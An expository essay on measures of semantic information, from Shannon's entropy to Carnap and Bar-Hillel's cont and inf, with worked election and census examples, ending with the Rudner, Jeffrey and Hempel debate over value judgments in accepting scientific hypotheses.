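# Measures of semantic information and their role in deciding what to accept

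## Why truth alone cannot decide what to accept

A measure of semantic information is a number that represents how much information a statement gives about the world. "It will rain tomorrow or it will not" gives none, "it will rain tomorrow" gives some, and "it will rain tomorrow from nine until noon" gives more. Philosophers and logicians have worked on such measures since 1952, when Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published the first detailed theory. The measures bear on an older question in the theory of knowledge, which is when a person who has evidence but no proof should accept a statement as true. If the person considers only the chance of being right, the best choice is the least informative statement available.

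In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James divided the duty of an inquirer into two laws, "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" The laws are separate because a person who avoids one falsehood may still fall into another, or believe nothing at all. The English mathematician William Clifford had argued that nobody should ever believe anything on insufficient evidence, and James took this as a decision to put the avoidance of error first. He compared Clifford to a general who would keep his soldiers out of battle forever to spare them a single wound. James thought that in science an observer can nearly always wait for more evidence. But he argued that in choices nobody can put off, above all religious faith, a person who waits also risks missing a truth.

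Either law leads to absurdity when a person follows it alone. Skipper points out in *Belief Gambles in Epistemic Decision Theory* that someone who cares only about gaining truths should believe everything, however improbable. She would then contradict herself, since she would believe every statement along with its denial. Someone who cares only about avoiding falsehoods should believe nothing, except perhaps logical truths, which carry no risk.

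### An election with three candidates

Suppose Dunn, Ortiz and Reed are standing for mayor, and exactly one of them will win. Each outcome is a possibility, a way things could turn out that completely answers the question "Who will win?" Together, the three outcomes form a partition, a list of mutually exclusive answers to a question, exactly one of which is true.

A proposition corresponds to the set of possibilities in which it is true. In an election between Dunn, Ortiz and Reed, "Dunn or Reed wins" corresponds to the set containing Dunn's victory and Reed's. Three possibilities yield 2³ = 8 such sets. A probability measure divides a total of 1 among the possibilities, and a proposition's probability is the sum of the shares in its set. When the shares express a person's confidence, they are her credences. Suppose a voter who has read the polls has a credence of 0.6 that Dunn will win,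 0.3 that Ortiz will and 0.1 that Reed will.

| Proposition | Winners it rules out | Voter's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Dunn wins and Dunn does not win | Dunn, Ortiz, Reed | 0 |
| Reed wins | Dunn, Ortiz | 0.1 |
| Ortiz wins | Dunn, Reed | 0.3 |
| Ortiz or Reed wins | Dunn | 0.4 |
| Dunn wins | Ortiz, Reed | 0.6 |
| Dunn or Reed wins | Ortiz | 0.7 |
| Dunn or Ortiz wins | Reed | 0.9 |
| Dunn, Ortiz or Reed wins | nobody | 1 |

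The first proposition is a contradiction. The last counts as a logical truth, because the example assumes that one of the three wins.

A proposition A entails a proposition B when B is true in every possibility in which A is true. The probability of B is then the probability of A plus the probability of any other possibilities in which B is true. Since probabilities are never negative, A can't be more probable than B. For example, "Dunn wins" has probability 0.6 and entails "Dunn or Reed wins", which has probability 0.7 because it adds Reed's 0.1. A also rules out every possibility that B rules out, so it is at least as informative. "Dunn or Reed wins" excludes Ortiz, while "Dunn wins" excludes both Ortiz and Reed.

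In 1934 the philosopher Karl Popper defined the empirical content of a theory as the class of observation statements that would refute it. He noted that a theory with more content is logically less probable. From this he concluded that scientists should prefer the theories that rule out the most, because observers can test those most severely.

Entailment ranks only some pairs of sentences by content. "Dunn wins" and "Ortiz or Reed wins" exclude each other, so neither entails the other, and nothing so far settles which has more content. The voter's credences are a poor guide. She gives "Ortiz or Reed wins" a credence of 0.4 and "Dunn wins" 0.6, but the less probable sentence excludes only one winner, while "Dunn wins" excludes two. Her credences reflect the polls, which did not change what either sentence rules out.

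A false statement can also be very informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer whose event will have exactly 200 guests. The forecast "201 guests" is false and "between 100 and 200 guests" is true, but the false forecast is more informative on any natural understanding of the word, because it allows only one number while the true one allows 101. A caterer might reasonably prefer the false forecast.

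### From credence to acceptance

A voter with a credence of 0.6 in Dunn's victory is not yet committed to anything. Hempel (1981) illustrates this with a weather forecast in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*. The same data can give "rain tomorrow" a probability of 0.75 and "no rain tomorrow" a probability of 0.25 without contradiction, because neither probability is enough to justify asserting the statement. To accept a proposition is to go further and add it to the statements one takes as true in further inquiry. Once the voter accepts that Dunn will win, she can move on from who will be mayor to what Dunn will do about the buses. Later evidence may still lead her to withdraw her acceptance.

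Suspending judgment about a proposition means accepting neither it nor its negation, and suspension can be partial. Isaac Levi, an American philosopher who worked on rules of acceptance from the 1960s on, held that two people with conflicting views can retreat to exactly what their views share, as Olsson (2006) describes in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*. If one person has accepted that Dunn wins and another that Ortiz wins, the shared position is "Dunn or Ortiz wins". Both then suspend judgment between Dunn and Ortiz but still accept that Reed loses.

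Keeping credences and accepting nothing may not avoid the difficulty. Hempel argues that people must eventually decide which hypotheses to rely on, in research as much as in practice. Skipper suspects that a conflict like the one James described also arises for credences. Many philosophers grade credences by scoring rules under which each person expects her own credences to be the most accurate. Under such a rule, a person with a credence of 0.5 in heads expects no gain from moving to 0.8. But the rule does not establish that her evidence supported 0.5, and Skipper holds that requiring her credence to fit her evidence already gives avoiding error more weight than gaining truth.

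Decision theory offers a way to state the weighing. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each utility multiplied by the probability of that outcome, and the usual rule is to choose the act with the highest sum. Let a true belief be worth 1, a false belief −c, and suspension 0. For a proposition of probability p,

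expected utility of accepting = p − (1 − p)c = (1 + c)p − c.

This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If avoiding an error matters as much as gaining a truth (c = 1), the threshold is 1/2, and the voter should accept that Dunn wins. If it matters twice as much (c = 2), the threshold is 2/3, and she should suspend judgment. A follower of Clifford would choose a very large c.

James thought that only a person's temperament could determine this weight. Skipper's results suggest that it is at least hard to derive from anything uncontroversial. Almost everyone agrees that a true belief is better than suspension and that suspension is better than a false belief. Almost everyone also agrees that nobody should take an option when another is at least as good in every possibility and better in some. Skipper proves that someone can follow these principles and still believe that a fair coin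 will land heads. With c = 0.5, that belief has an expected utility of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is higher than that of suspension.

There is a further trouble that no choice of c removes. Suppose that the voter must name the strongest proposition she is willing to accept, out of the eight in the table. The quantity (1 + c)p − c rises with p for every c that is not negative. "Dunn or Ortiz wins" therefore always does better than "Dunn wins", and "Dunn, Ortiz or Reed wins" does best of all, with a score of exactly 1. A voter who values all truths equally and dislikes error to any degree at all will end by accepting that somebody wins. (A rule that lets her accept every proposition above a fixed bar has a different defect, which appears in large lotteries.)

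An inquirer who cares only about truth has no reason to prefer truths that say more. In *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible*, Levi (2016) writes that James ought to have said "Seek Information and avoid Error". A section heading in Levi's *Deliberate Expansion* (2004) instead has "Valuable Information", and the adjective matters because extra information may not help answer the question at hand. A voter who accepts that Dunn wins and that Dunn owns a grey cat has accepted more than one who accepts only that Dunn wins, but she knows no more about who will be mayor. The partition, which divides the possibilities into rival answers to the question, determines which information counts as an answer.

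Information cannot be the only aim either. If the voter simply wanted to rule out as many winners as possible, she would accept the contradiction, which rules out all three. She needs both aims and a rate of exchange between them. As a toy rule, let a true answer earn one point for each winner that it rules out, and let any false answer cost c points. Then the three serious contenders have these expected utilities:

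- "Dunn wins": 0.6 × 2 − 0.4c = 1.2 − 0.4c
- "Dunn or Ortiz wins": 0.9 × 1 − 0.1c = 0.9 − 0.1c
- "Dunn, Ortiz or Reed wins": 0

If c is below 1, the voter should accept that Dunn wins. If c is between 1 and 9, she should accept only that Reed loses, and if it is above 9, she should suspend judgment. The contradiction is certain to be false, so it scores −c and never has the highest score. This pattern is already more sensible than what either of James's laws produces alone.

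Counting winners is a crude way to measure content, though, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the voter divides Reed's victory into a narrow win and a landslide, with a credence of 0.05 in each, "Dunn wins" rules out three possibilities and "Dunn or Ortiz wins" rules out two. Their scores become 1.8 − 0.4c and 1.8 − 0.1c, so the weaker answer now scores higher for every positive c. At c = 0.5, the advice to the voter changes from "accept that Dunn wins" to "accept that Reed loses", although she has learned nothing new about the election. A usable rule needs a better-founded measure of content than a count, and some account of which partition to apply it to.

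### Shannon's measure of messages

Communication engineers already had a measure of information by this time. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) addressed the problem of reproducing at one place a message selected at another. The designer of a telegraph or telephone system does not know which message a customer will send, so the system has to work for every possible message. Shannon measured the information in selecting one of several equally likely messages by the logarithm of their number. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the number of bits is the number of times one must halve the set of messages to get down to one. Eight messages give 3 bits, and a teletype machine with 32 symbols produces 5 bits per symbol.

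Shannon preferred the logarithm of the number of possible states to the number itself, partly because people expect two punched cards to hold twice as much information as one. The number of states of the pair is the product of the numbers for the single cards, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

When messages are not equally likely, a message of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so rarer messages carry more. Shannon gives the letter E a frequency of 0.12 in English and the letter W a frequency of 0.02, so an E carries about 3.1 bits and a W about 5.6. Telegraph engineers had used this difference in frequency long before, by giving E the shortest signal, a single dot.

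Shannon's measure of information does not depend on what messages mean. He called their meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and Warren Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, warned that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information by this measure. Shannon illustrated how meaningless text can resemble English by choosing words at random, according to how often each word follows the one before. In the resulting text, a run of ten words could pass for English although nobody had meant anything by it.

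In the election example, Shannon's measure gives different figures for the same news. Take an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, with all 27 symbols equally likely, so that each symbol carries log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits. The telegram DUNN WON has eight symbols and carries 38 bits, as does any string of eight random letters. The telegram ORTIZ LOST AND REED LOST has 24 symbols and carries 114 bits, but it rules out the same two candidates and leaves the same winner. If the sender and receiver have agreed beforehand on three equally likely signals, one for each result, the same news takes only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The figures differ because Shannon's measure depends on the set of signals that could have been sent, which makes it the right measure for an engineer who has to pay for the wire.

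*An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) describes communication theory as a measure of "the statistical rarity of a message" and proposes to measure the content of sentences instead. It requires that one sentence's information include another's exactly when the first sentence entails the second. Logical truths then carry the least information and contradictions the most. The sentence "17 × 19 = 323" carries none, even though a schoolchild might learn something from it. The requirement implies that "Dunn wins" carries more information than "Dunn or Reed wins", but it does not rank "Dunn wins" against "Ortiz or Reed wins", because neither entails the other. To compare such pairs numerically, Carnap and Bar-Hillel used logical probability, which is the probability that a sentence of a language has before any evidence comes in.

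## 1952–1953: Carnap and Bar-Hillel's two measures of content

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Austrian-Israeli philosopher, had a manuscript on information by early 1952. Carnap noted in his diary on 2 March that he had been working on it (*Tagebuch 20. XII. 1951*). The two issued a joint report in October through the electronics laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bar-Hillel and Carnap then presented the theory in a philosophy journal, in *Semantic Information* (1953). As paraphrased in *Philosophy of Science (notes)* (2012), they began by granting that communication theory had achieved important results quickly because it ignored meaning, then complained that impatient scientists applied its theorems to "information" in the everyday sense.

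The theory applies only to declarative sentences, and it leaves out what a speaker means to convey and what a particular listener learns. Carnap and Bar-Hillel suggested thinking of the information in a sentence as what an "ideal" receiver would get from it. This receiver has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and sees at once everything that follows from whatever else she knows. They compared her to the ideal gas of physics, a useful idea although no real gas is ideal. A real tenant may know every clause of a lease without noticing that two of them together oblige him to pay for the roof. An ideal receiver who knew the same clauses would notice, so the sentence "the tenant pays for the roof" would add nothing to what she knew.

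### A census of three people

Carnap and Bar-Hillel worked with very simple languages. Each has a finite number of predicates, such as "is male", that apply to one individual at a time, and names for a finite number of individuals. Their running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, a, b and c. The census taker records whether each inhabitant is male or female and young or old. That makes six questions with two possible answers each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible results.

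A state description is a sentence that answers all six questions, and so describes one complete possibility. One of the 64 is "a is old and male, b is young and male, and c is young and female". A language of this kind can express "exactly two inhabitants are young" by listing the ways that could happen, but it cannot express a length or a weight.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel required that information follow entailment, so they treated the information in a sentence as a set. They considered the set of all sentences that the sentence entails, and also that set without its logical truths. They instead defined the content of a sentence as the set of the negations of all the state descriptions it excludes, because this definition made amounts of information easier to define.

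The sentence "a is female", for example, excludes the 32 state descriptions in which a is male. It therefore entails the negations of those 32 state descriptions, and these negations are its content. Each negation rules out a single possibility, which is the least that a sentence can rule out without being a logical truth. The negation of the state description above is "a is young or female, or b is old or female, or c is old or male". Since each negation matches one excluded possibility, one can also think of a sentence's content as the set of possibilities it rules out. The requirement then holds, since a sentence i entails a sentence j exactly when i rules out everything that j rules out.

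To turn content into an amount, Carnap and Bar-Hillel used a logical probability m. It gives every state description a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The value m(i) is the total weight of the state descriptions in which i is true. They then defined two measures:

cont(i) = 1 − m(i)

inf(i) = −log₂ m(i)

The first is the total weight of the possibilities that i rules out. The second has the form of Shannon's measure for a single message, with logical probability in place of the frequency of a signal. If every state description in the census has a weight of 1/64, the measures give these values:

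| Sentence | State descriptions left open | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is female | 32 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a is male and young, b is female and young | 4 | 0.9375 | 4 |
| one full state description | 1 | 63/64 ≈ 0.984 | 6 |
| the negation of that state description | 63 | 1/64 ≈ 0.016 | 0.023 |

The second sentence answers four of the six questions, and so picks out one of 16 equally probable combinations for a and b.

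With a fixed m, cont and inf always rank sentences in the same order of content, because both rise as m falls. But they differ in how much more content they assign to one sentence than to another. Completing the census after the first four answers raises inf by half, from 4 bits to 6, but raises cont by only 5 percent. This difference matters to anyone who weighs content against the risk of error, because the result depends on the size of the gain in content.

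### Why there are two measures

The cont of two sentences together equals the sum of their separate cont values exactly when the sentences share no content, meaning that they exclude none of the same possibilities. This is a natural condition for adding amounts of information, because it avoids counting an excluded possibility twice.

The sentences "a is male" and "a is female or b is male" do not rule out any of the same state descriptions. The first rules out the 32 in which a is female, and the second rules out the 16 in which a is male and b is female. Their conjunction is equivalent to "a and b are both male", which rules out 32 + 16 = 48 of the 64 state descriptions, so its cont is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

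inf doesn't add up for this pair. "a is male" has 1 bit and "a is female or b is male" has log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, a sum of about 1.415. But "a and b are both male" leaves a quarter of the possibilities open and so has 2 bits. The second sentence is worth more after the first than it is alone. On its own it cuts the list from 64 to 48, but someone who already knows that a is male can use it to cut the list from 32 to 16, which is a full halving.

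Another natural condition for adding contents is that the sentences are probabilistically independent, meaning that the truth of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that m(i and j) = m(i) × m(j). In the census, "a is male" and "a is young" are independent. Each has a probability of 1/2, and their conjunction has a probability of 1/4. Since the logarithm turns products into sums, the conjunction's inf is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. The two cont values add up to 1, but the conjunction's cont is only 0.75, because both sentences rule out the 16 state descriptions in which a is an old woman.

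Carnap and Bar-Hillel developed inf because they were dissatisfied with cont. Suppose a receiver who knows nothing about inhabitant a learns a series of independent facts about her, one predicate at a time. By cont, the first fact adds 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. They thought an independent fact should add the same amount whenever it arrives. They therefore required the values of independent sentences to add up, and set the value of a single atomic sentence at 1. A conjunction of n independent atomic sentences then has the value n. Its probability is (1/2)ⁿ, so its value is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. They extended this formula to all sentences.

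inf has a strange feature of its own. Two sentences together never have more cont than the sum of their separate values, but they can have far more inf. In a language with six predicates there are 64 kinds of individual. Suppose that one sentence places a among 32 of these kinds, a second places a among another 32, and the two lists have only one kind in common. Each sentence has 1 bit. Together they have 6 bits, three times the sum. Carnap and Bar-Hillel defended this result on the grounds that the second sentence, vague as it is alone, makes the description of a completely specific once the first is known.

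In another of their examples, a receiver of the census gets a series of messages, each of which rules out one of the 64 state descriptions. Every message adds 1/64 to cont. The first message adds about 0.023 bits to inf, the message that reduces the list from four possibilities to three adds 0.415, the next adds 0.585, and the one that leaves a single possibility adds 1 bit. The increments to inf grow because each message rules out a larger proportion of the remaining possibilities, while cont depends only on how much has been ruled out in total. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that the ordinary idea of an amount of information contains at least two ideas, which no single measure can satisfy.

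### Information relative to what someone knows

A sentence may be news to one person and add nothing for another. To handle this, Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined the information of j relative to i as the information in i and j together, minus the information in i alone. For cont this gives

cont(j/i) = cont(i and j) − cont(i) = m(i) − m(i and j) = m(i and not j).

The material conditional "if i then j" is false in just one case, when i is true and j is false. The possibilities it rules out are therefore the ones in which "i and not j" is true, and so

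cont(j/i) = cont(if i then j).

Someone who already knows i gains as much cont from the conditional as from j. This is reasonable for an ideal receiver, who can immediately derive j from i and the conditional.

For inf, the subtraction of logarithms becomes a division of probabilities:

inf(j/i) = log₂ m(i) − log₂ m(i and j) = −log₂ [m(i and j) / m(i)].

The ratio in brackets is the probability of j given i. In the earlier example, where i is "a is male" and j is "a is female or b is male", that probability is 1/2. Learning j after i therefore halves the remaining probability and adds 1 bit, which adding the separate values undercounted. Measured by cont, j adds 0.25, the same as its value alone, because the two sentences share no content.

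Once a person's evidence is fixed, both relative measures rank statements in the reverse order of their probability. For cont, this is because the relative measure equals m(i) × (1 − the probability of j given i), and m(i) is the same for every j. Relative information is therefore a poor measure of how much an answer rules out. Suppose the three candidates for mayor, Dunn, Ortiz and Reed, each have a logical probability of 1/3 before any polls. "Dunn wins" then has 1.58 bits and "Ortiz or Reed wins" has 0.58, which fits, since the first rules out two winners and the second only one. After the polls, the voter has a credence of 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. With those credences as the probabilities given her evidence, "Dunn wins" has only 0.74 bits and "Ortiz or Reed wins" has 1.32. The order has reversed because the relative measure reflects how surprised the voter would be. Anyone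 who puts content into a rule of acceptance, as Hempel later did, has to decide which of these quantities to use.

### Expected information

Before an experiment, nobody knows which result will occur, or how much information it will carry. But an experimenter can calculate an estimate. She multiplies the information in each possible result by the probability of that result on her evidence, and adds the products. With inf, and with results of probability p₁, p₂ and so on, the estimate is

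p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Shannon used the same formula for the average information per message from a source, and called it entropy after a quantity in statistical mechanics. His probabilities are the frequencies with which a source sends its messages, whereas Carnap and Bar-Hillel's are the degrees to which evidence supports the possible results. For the voter with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected information in the news of who won is about 1.30 bits. It would be highest, at 1.58 bits, if she thought the three candidates equally likely to win, and zero if she were certain of the winner.

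The formula also gives a way to rate a test. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagined an examiner who wants to know whether a man named Jones is bright, average or dull, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A direct and perfect measurement would be expected to yield

1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

The examiner has only a written test. A bright person scores high or middling with equal probability, and a dull person scores low or middling with equal probability. An average person has a probability of 1/2 of a middling score and 1/4 each of a high or a low one. A high score has an overall probability of 1/4. It shows that Jones isn't dull, but leaves "bright" and "average" equally probable, so that 1 bit remains to be learned. A low score does the same for "dull" and "average". A middling score, with a probability of 1/2, leaves the probabilities exactly where they were, with 1.5 bits still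 to learn. The expected remainder is

1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1.5 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25 bits,

so the test can be expected to supply only 0.25 of the 1.5 bits. Shannon had called the corresponding remainder in a noisy telegraph line the equivocation.

A piece of evidence can leave an inquirer less certain than before. In a race between two candidates, a voter who is 90 percent sure who will win has an expected 0.47 bits to learn from the election result. If a scandal reduces her confidence to 50 percent, she has 1 bit to learn. But Carnap and Bar-Hillel proved that the amount she expects to have left to learn after seeing new evidence is never greater than the amount she has to learn now. Expected information can therefore help to decide which test to run or which poll to pay for. It is an average over all the possible answers, so it doesn't tell the voter which answer to accept.

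### Which weights to use

The values in the census table depend on giving every state description the same weight. Carnap and Bar-Hillel recommended this measure where only deductive reasoning matters, partly because it makes the arithmetic easy. But they wrote that if one uses it, "experience cannot teach us anything about the future". If the census taker has found that a and b are male, the probability that c is male is still 1/2, and it would stay at 1/2 after a thousand men in a row.

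For inductive reasoning, they required that one instance of a property make a further instance more probable. Of the many measures that meet this condition, they favoured m*, which Carnap had defined in his earlier work on probability. Under m*, state descriptions that differ only in which person is which belong to the same group. For example, the three state descriptions with two young men and one old woman form one group. The 64 state descriptions fall into 20 groups, each with a weight of 1/20 divided equally among its members.

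As a result, uniform populations get more weight than mixed ones. "a, b and c are all young men" is alone in its group and keeps the whole 1/20. A state description in which no two people are alike shares its group with five others and gets 1/120. The change affects both probability and content:

| | Equal weights | m* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a and b are both male | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| cont of "a and b are both male" | 0.75 | 0.7 |
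| inf of "a and b are both male" | 2 bits | 1.737 bits |
| Probability that c is male, given that a and b are | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| inf of "c is male", given that a and b are | 1 bit | 0.585 bits |

The choice of weights can also change which of two sentences is more informative. "All three are young men" leaves one state description open, while "a is a young man, and of b and c one is an old man and the other a young woman" leaves two. With equal weights, the first sentence has 6 bits and the second has 5. With m*, the first has log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits and the second has log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9. The second sentence counts as more informative under m*, although it rules out fewer possibilities, because m* gives less weight to state descriptions in which the individuals differ.

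The inductive weights also make cont give odd results as evidence changes. Carnap and Bar-Hillel worked through a language with one predicate, such as "is male", and evidence about ten people. If all ten are men, m* gives the next person a probability of 11/12 of being a man. If five are men and five are women, the probability is 1/2. By inf, "the next person is a man" adds 0.126 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, so the less expected prediction adds more. By cont, it adds about 0.0076 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second, so the more probable prediction adds 42 times as much. This happens because relative cont includes the probability of the evidence as a factor, and a given sequence of five men and five women is much less probable under m* than ten men. It therefore makes sense to compare relative cont only between hypotheses on the same evidence.

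In their report, Carnap and Bar-Hillel required that sentences with no predicates in common be independent under any proper m, but m*, the measure they favoured, slightly violates this requirement. It gives "a and b are both male" a probability of 0.3, "a and b are both young" also 0.3, and "a and b are both male and young" 0.1, where independence would require 0.09. The inf of the combined sentence therefore doesn't quite equal the sum of the infs of the other two.

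The argument for measuring content with equal weights is that what a sentence rules out shouldn't depend on what anybody expects. The argument for m* is that a receiver who learns from experience gets less information from the third man than from the first. Both arguments can be right, since they concern different quantities. An inquirer could use one set of weights to measure how much an answer says and another to judge how probable it is. But Carnap and Bar-Hillel used a single m for both, so the more probable a sentence was before any evidence, the less content it had.

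### Which language to use

Counting the winners that an answer rules out fails as a measure of content because the count changes when someone divides one possibility into two. The measure cont avoids part of this problem. If Dunn, Ortiz and Reed each have a weight of 1/3, "Dunn or Ortiz wins" has a cont of 1/3. Dividing Reed's victory into a narrow win and a landslide doesn't change this value if the two parts share Reed's 1/3. But if someone reassigns the weights so that each of the four possibilities gets 1/4, the value rises to 1/2.

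When the state descriptions in the census have equal weights, adding a predicate to the language doesn't change a statement's cont. Suppose the census taker also records whether each person has a job. There are now 512 state descriptions, and "a is female" rules out 256 of them, where it used to rule out 32 of 64. Its cont is still 0.5, because the new predicate divides every old state description into the same number of parts.

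m* is less stable. In a language whose only predicate is "is male", it gives "a and b are both male" a probability of 1/3. Adding the predicate "is young" lowers this to 0.3, although the sentence doesn't mention age. The probability that c is male, given that a and b are, falls from 3/4 to 2/3. Someone who makes predictions with m* must therefore decide which predicates belong in the language before predicting anything, including predicates that will play no part in the prediction.

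Replacing a language's predicates can change a sentence's value under either measure. Suppose that young men, and nobody else, are liable for military service. In the census language, "a is liable" means "a is male and young". This sentence has a cont of 0.75 and an inf of 2 bits, while "a is not liable" has a cont of 0.25 and an inf of 0.415 bits. An army clerk might instead use a language with the single predicate "is liable". Carnap and Bar-Hillel required a measure to treat every predicate and its negation alike, so in the clerk's language both sentences have a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1 bit.

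Carnap and Bar-Hillel proposed comparing languages by what they called efficiency. This is the expected information in a description of a new individual or occasion, divided by the highest figure that any language covering the same subject matter could reach. Their example is a language for the weather with three predicates: "warm" (above 75 °F), "temperate" (between 40 and 75) and "cold" (below 40). It works well for a New Yorker, but if she moves to San Francisco she will report "temperate" nearly every day. If she expects that report 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent, the expected information in a report is 0.57 bits. With three equally frequent predicates it would be 1.58 bits, so her language has an efficiency of about 36 percent. They advised her to move the boundaries to 50 and 60 degrees.

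They also hoped that efficiency would make it less arbitrary to treat a predicate and its negation alike, since this treatment gives a language the highest possible efficiency before any evidence. This argument is weak because the clerk's and the census taker's languages both treat their predicates this way. Both start at the maximum, so initial efficiency gives no reason to prefer either. Later evidence can favor one, but only as the more useful language for describing a particular place. The New Yorker's switch to a new language doesn't mean that her old one assigned the wrong amount of content to "it is above 75 degrees."

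Combining two vocabularies doesn't always help either. Equal weights on the three original predicates give "above 75" a probability of 1/3, and equal weights on the new ones give "above 60" a probability of 1/3. No single measure can assign both values if it gives any weight to temperatures between 60 and 75. A language with all four boundaries divides temperatures into five ranges, and equal weights on those give "above 75" a probability of 1/5 and "above 60" a probability of 2/5. The combined language can express everything the other two can, but it gives a third set of values.

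The size of the language causes a further difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original theory kept to a finite number of names and predicates because taking all the sentences of English into account would mean considering infinitely many possibilities. In the 1970s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka extended the theory to all of predicate logic, which also covers relations between individuals. But infinite populations cause problems for both sets of weights. In a community of n people, equal weights give "everyone is male" a probability of (1/2)ⁿ, while m* gives it 1/(n + 1) in a language with that one predicate. Both probabilities approach 0 as n grows, so the cont of "everyone is male" approaches 1, as does the cont of "everyone is female". In the limit, "somebody is female" has no content, although it isn't a logical truth. Carnap and Bar-Hillel knew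 that their measures would break one of their own requirements in an infinite system. This is a serious limitation for a theory of scientific laws, because many laws are meant to hold however many cases there are.

These difficulties don't defeat the project, because Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined every amount of information relative to a language. They also admitted that their languages were too simple for most of science. Within one language, the measures can rank sentences even when neither entails the other. For example, "a is male and young" and "a is female" are incompatible, but every m that treats each predicate and its negation alike gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, and so makes the first more informative. The reversal between equal weights and m* shows, however, that people who want to compare contents must sometimes agree on the weights as well as the language.

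Two commentators on the mayoral race can agree on the list of candidates and still disagree about which statements are more informative. Suppose that Dunn and Ortiz belong to one party and Reed to another. The first commentator gives each candidate a weight of 1/3. The second divides the weight equally between the parties first, and so gives Reed 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Both find "Dunn wins" more informative than "Ortiz or Reed wins", with cont values of 2/3 against 1/3 for the first commentator and 3/4 against 1/4 for the second. But the first finds "Reed wins" twice as informative as "Dunn or Ortiz wins", while the second finds them equally informative. They can explain their disagreement by what each wants to know, the name of the mayor or the party in office, but neither can show by calculation that the other has chosen the wrong weights.

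## 1953–1962: Rudner, Jeffrey and Hempel on accepting a hypothesis

Carnap and Bar-Hillel measured how much information a sentence carries, but they gave no rule for when to accept one. Philosophers of science were arguing over that question in the same years. At first they argued about the consequences of being wrong and did not consider information content.

### The cost of a mistake

The American philosopher Richard Rudner claimed in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without making a moral judgment. Other philosophers had already argued that science involves value judgments, because somebody must decide whether to do science at all and which problems to study, and because scientists have ordinary human preferences. Rudner thought these arguments too weak, because an opponent could reply that such decisions come before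 the research begins and that a good scientist keeps her preferences out of her results. He therefore looked for a value judgment within the research itself.

Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that her evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should require a very high probability, while weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

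Statisticians make a decision of this kind when they choose a significance level. In the long run, a test at the 5 percent level rejects a true hypothesis one time in twenty, and a test at the 1 percent level does so one time in a hundred. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. He also wondered what probability the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had required for the hypothesis that the explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

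Hempel put numbers on a version of the drug example in his paper of 1981, which Hempel had prepared for a colloquium in Rudner's memory. A firm has made a batch of tablets. Too much of the active ingredient is poisonous, and too little has no effect. Chemists analyse a random sample, and their findings give a probability of 0.75 to the hypothesis that every tablet in the batch is safe and effective. The possible outcomes have these utilities:

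| | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and sell the tablets | 200 | −1,000 |
| Reject and hold them back | −60 | 300 |

The expected utilities are

accept: 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 1,000 = 150 − 250 = −100

reject: 0.75 × (−60) + 0.25 × 300 = −45 + 75 = 30.

(A digital copy of Hempel's paper gives −150 for accepting, but 150 − 250 is −100, and rejecting is better either way.) The firm should hold the tablets back, although the hypothesis is three times as likely to be true as false. With these utilities, selling is better only if the probability exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83.

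### Reporting probabilities instead

Richard Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that anyone who accepts hypotheses in this way has to make value judgments, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he gave the example of a polio vaccine. A laboratory tests a sample from one lot and finds no live virus, which gives some probability to the hypothesis that the whole lot is free of it. That probability might be high enough for a veterinarian to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a physician to inoculate children. The hypothesis does not specify who will receive the vaccine, so it does not determine how serious a mistake would be.

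Hempel's tablets illustrate the same point. Suppose a veterinarian wants them for sick pets, so that selling bad tablets has a utility of −100 instead of −1,000. If the other utilities stay the same, accepting has an expected utility of 150 − 25 = 125, against 30 for rejecting. The decision therefore changes from rejecting to accepting, although the hypothesis and the evidence are the same.

Jeffrey argued against holding a hypothesis to the standard of its most demanding use, because that standard would be too strict for every less demanding use. The veterinarian, for example, would have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. The problem is worse for a scientific law, because people may rely on it in many decisions with very different stakes. He suggested that scientists report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the physician and the veterinarian to make their own decisions.

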